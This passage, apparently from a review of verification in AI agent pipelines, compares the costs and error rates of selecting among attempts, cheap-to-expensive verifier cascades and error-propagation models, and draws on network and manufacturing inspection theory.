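VeriHarness is cheap partly because the provider charges less for text it has already processed. At full price, choosing among the attempts would cost $5.40 and $13.06. These figures also exclude the cost of the ten attempts themselves. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten come to nearly $40. The comparison between methods that chose among attempts is fair because they all had the same ten. But a developer who now runs the agent once would have to pay for nine more attempts, and the experiment doesn't show what spending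 that money on checking a single attempt would achieve.

Disagreement between the attempts was a good guide to where checking would help. On one benchmark, choosing among Claude's attempts gained 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed and only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. But agreement was poor evidence of truth, since 34% of the claims shared by all ten attempts were wrong. The copy that looked for shared errors never rejected a correct claim on this benchmark, but it confirmed some wrong ones. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step.

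### Sending only doubtful claims to a costly verifier

A cascade checks every claim with a cheap verifier and sends only the uncertain ones to an expensive verifier. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a test of a cascade on 495 claims that people had already compared with a document. Both authors work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells RAG services. The cheap verifier, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The cascade passed 29.9% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model.

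| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra but accepted more unsupported claims. Sending a similar share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random did about as well, with 73.4% accuracy at $2.81. Most of the saving therefore came from using GPT-6 Astra less, and the test detected little benefit from Jev's probabilities.

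Checking a 30-claim report would cost 27 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 9 cents with the cascade. Saving 18 cents is hardly worth the extra misses. A cascade makes more sense when the expensive check runs new searches. At DeepFact-Eval's $1.16 per claim, checking all 30 would cost about $35.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out which cases to pass on. In simplified form, suppose the cheap verifier gives a claim a probability *W* of being right. Accepting a wrong claim costs *A*, rejecting a right one costs *B*, and the expensive check costs *c* and is always correct. The expected costs are then

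- accept: *A*(1 − *W*)
- reject: *BW*
- pass on: *c*

The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. If *A* is 20, *B* is 5 and *c* is 1, it accepts claims with a probability of being true above 95%, rejects those below 20% and passes the rest on.

This rule depends on accurate probabilities. Among claims to which Jev gave a probability of about 5%, 29% were supported. Based on Jev's estimate, the expected loss from rejecting such a claim in this example is 0.25 units. Based on the observed rate, it is 1.45 units, so the system should have passed the claim on.

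Kiyani and colleagues tested a version that adjusts its thresholds as it runs. On Sudoku puzzles, it reached 43.1% accuracy with 46% fewer expensive checks, compared with 44.2% when the expensive verifier checked everything. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where expensive checks per problem fell from 2.8 to 2 and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%. The method also randomly sends the expensive verifier a few cases where the cheap one is confident, because otherwise it could not detect the cheap one's confident errors.

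*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows why these random audits matter. In the paper's cascade, a small model answers every question, a verifier reads every answer, and a larger model replaces the rejected ones. The paper reports both measurements on real models and a simulation.

With real models, GPT-4o-mini as verifier missed 12% of the smallest model's errors on school mathematics, but 55% of those made by a 14-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 39% of the answers wrong. GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of these errors, so it accepted wrong answers to about 16% of all questions (0.39 × 0.42). GPT-4.1 missed only about 5% of the errors, which reduces that share to 2%, but it escalated 46% of the questions. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier cancels the saving. Even a perfect verifier would have escalated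 39%, though, so most of the cost comes from the small model's frequent errors.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the larger model's corrections, hoping it would need fewer of them. Instead, the true error rate of the delivered answers rose from 14% to as much as 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone.

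The simulation replaced the language models with simple classifiers and gave the verifier a fixed blind spot. Training did help there, but the error rate levelled off at 25% while the verifier's estimate was 4.6%. Four verifiers with independent blind spots reduced the error rate to 14%, while auditing 40% of items at random reduced it only to 22%. These figures depend on the blind spots built into the simulation, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how a real cascade would perform.

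### The end-to-end argument

Engineers faced a similar choice about where to put checks in early computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disks, memory, network and software can all damage the file. The program can reread the finished copy and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with the original's, instead of checking at each stage. If the two differ, it starts again. The program needs this final comparison however reliable the network is, and earlier checks only reduce how often it has to start again.

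Without the final comparison, a fault in a network at MIT corrupted part of an operating system's source code. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The owners of the source code had to compare their files with old printed listings.

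Early checks can still save time. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Saltzer and colleagues recommend making the network only reliable enough to avoid constant restarts.

The argument applies well to errors an agent introduces. In AI-Q's report on the US Space Force, comparing the final sentence with the original pages would have caught the unsupported claim, just as the final checksum would have caught the swapped bytes. Some evidence also supports using early checks to save work. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns word problems into mathematical models, checks its work before writing code. The checks used far fewer tokens than the modelling and coding, and the paper credits them with lowering total token use.

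The comparison fails when a page contains false information, since a perfect copy of a wrong file passes the checksum. Restarting is also less dependable for an agent, which may misread the article the same way again. If the agent researched the wrong trial, there is no original answer to compare with its report.

The file-transfer program doesn't treat the copy as complete until the checksums agree. An agent that sends an email halfway through a run has already delivered part of its work, so the email needs its own final check.

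### Inspection on a production line

Manufacturers have studied where to inspect parts on a production line since at least the 1960s. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) looked for where and how much to inspect to minimise the combined cost of inspection and scrapped parts. They used dynamic programming, which breaks a long series of decisions into smaller problems and reuses the solutions. They also showed that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point of the possible plans, which in simple models of this kind usually means inspecting either every part or none at each station. This is because, when all parts look alike, any saving from inspecting one applies equally to the rest.

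An agent's developer must also balance the cost of checks against wasted work. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* distinguishes repairable defects from unrepairable ones. This distinction applies to agents too, because an agent can correct its notes but not an email it has already sent.

The all-or-nothing result doesn't apply here, because claims and steps differ in ways the developer can see. So selective checks, like those Zou and colleagues tested on coding tasks, can be worthwhile.

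Other assumptions fail too. Early models assumed that inspectors make no mistakes. *Shortest Route Models* also assumes that defects occur independently and at known rates. But an agent's errors often share a cause, such as one false page, and developers seldom know the error rates. A false note can also lead to several false claims, whereas a bad part doesn't usually damage the parts next to it.

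Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, include this spread of errors. In their model, each step introduces a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches an error inherited from the previous step with probability ρ. If *m<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the work is wrong after step *t*, then

*m<sub>t+1</sub>* = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m<sub>t</sub>*

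If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error (*g* = 10%) and there are no checks, the work is wrong 41% of the time after five steps and 93% after 25. Checks that catch 20% of the errors inherited from earlier steps keep the error rate from rising above about 36%, however long the chain is. Checks that catch 60% keep it from rising above about 16%.

The model also gives a rule for when a single check pays. If the work reaching a step is wrong with probability μ and an error does harm λ, the check is worth its price *κ* when

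*κ* ≤ λ(1 − *g*)μρ

If λ is 50, *g* is 0.1, μ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.6, the check is worth up to 5.4 units. Anand and Singh tested these results almost entirely in simulation, so the tests don't show how well the rule works for real agents. The rule also counts only the harm at the current step, so it would undervalue a check on the agent's choice of trial, because a wrong choice wastes every later search.
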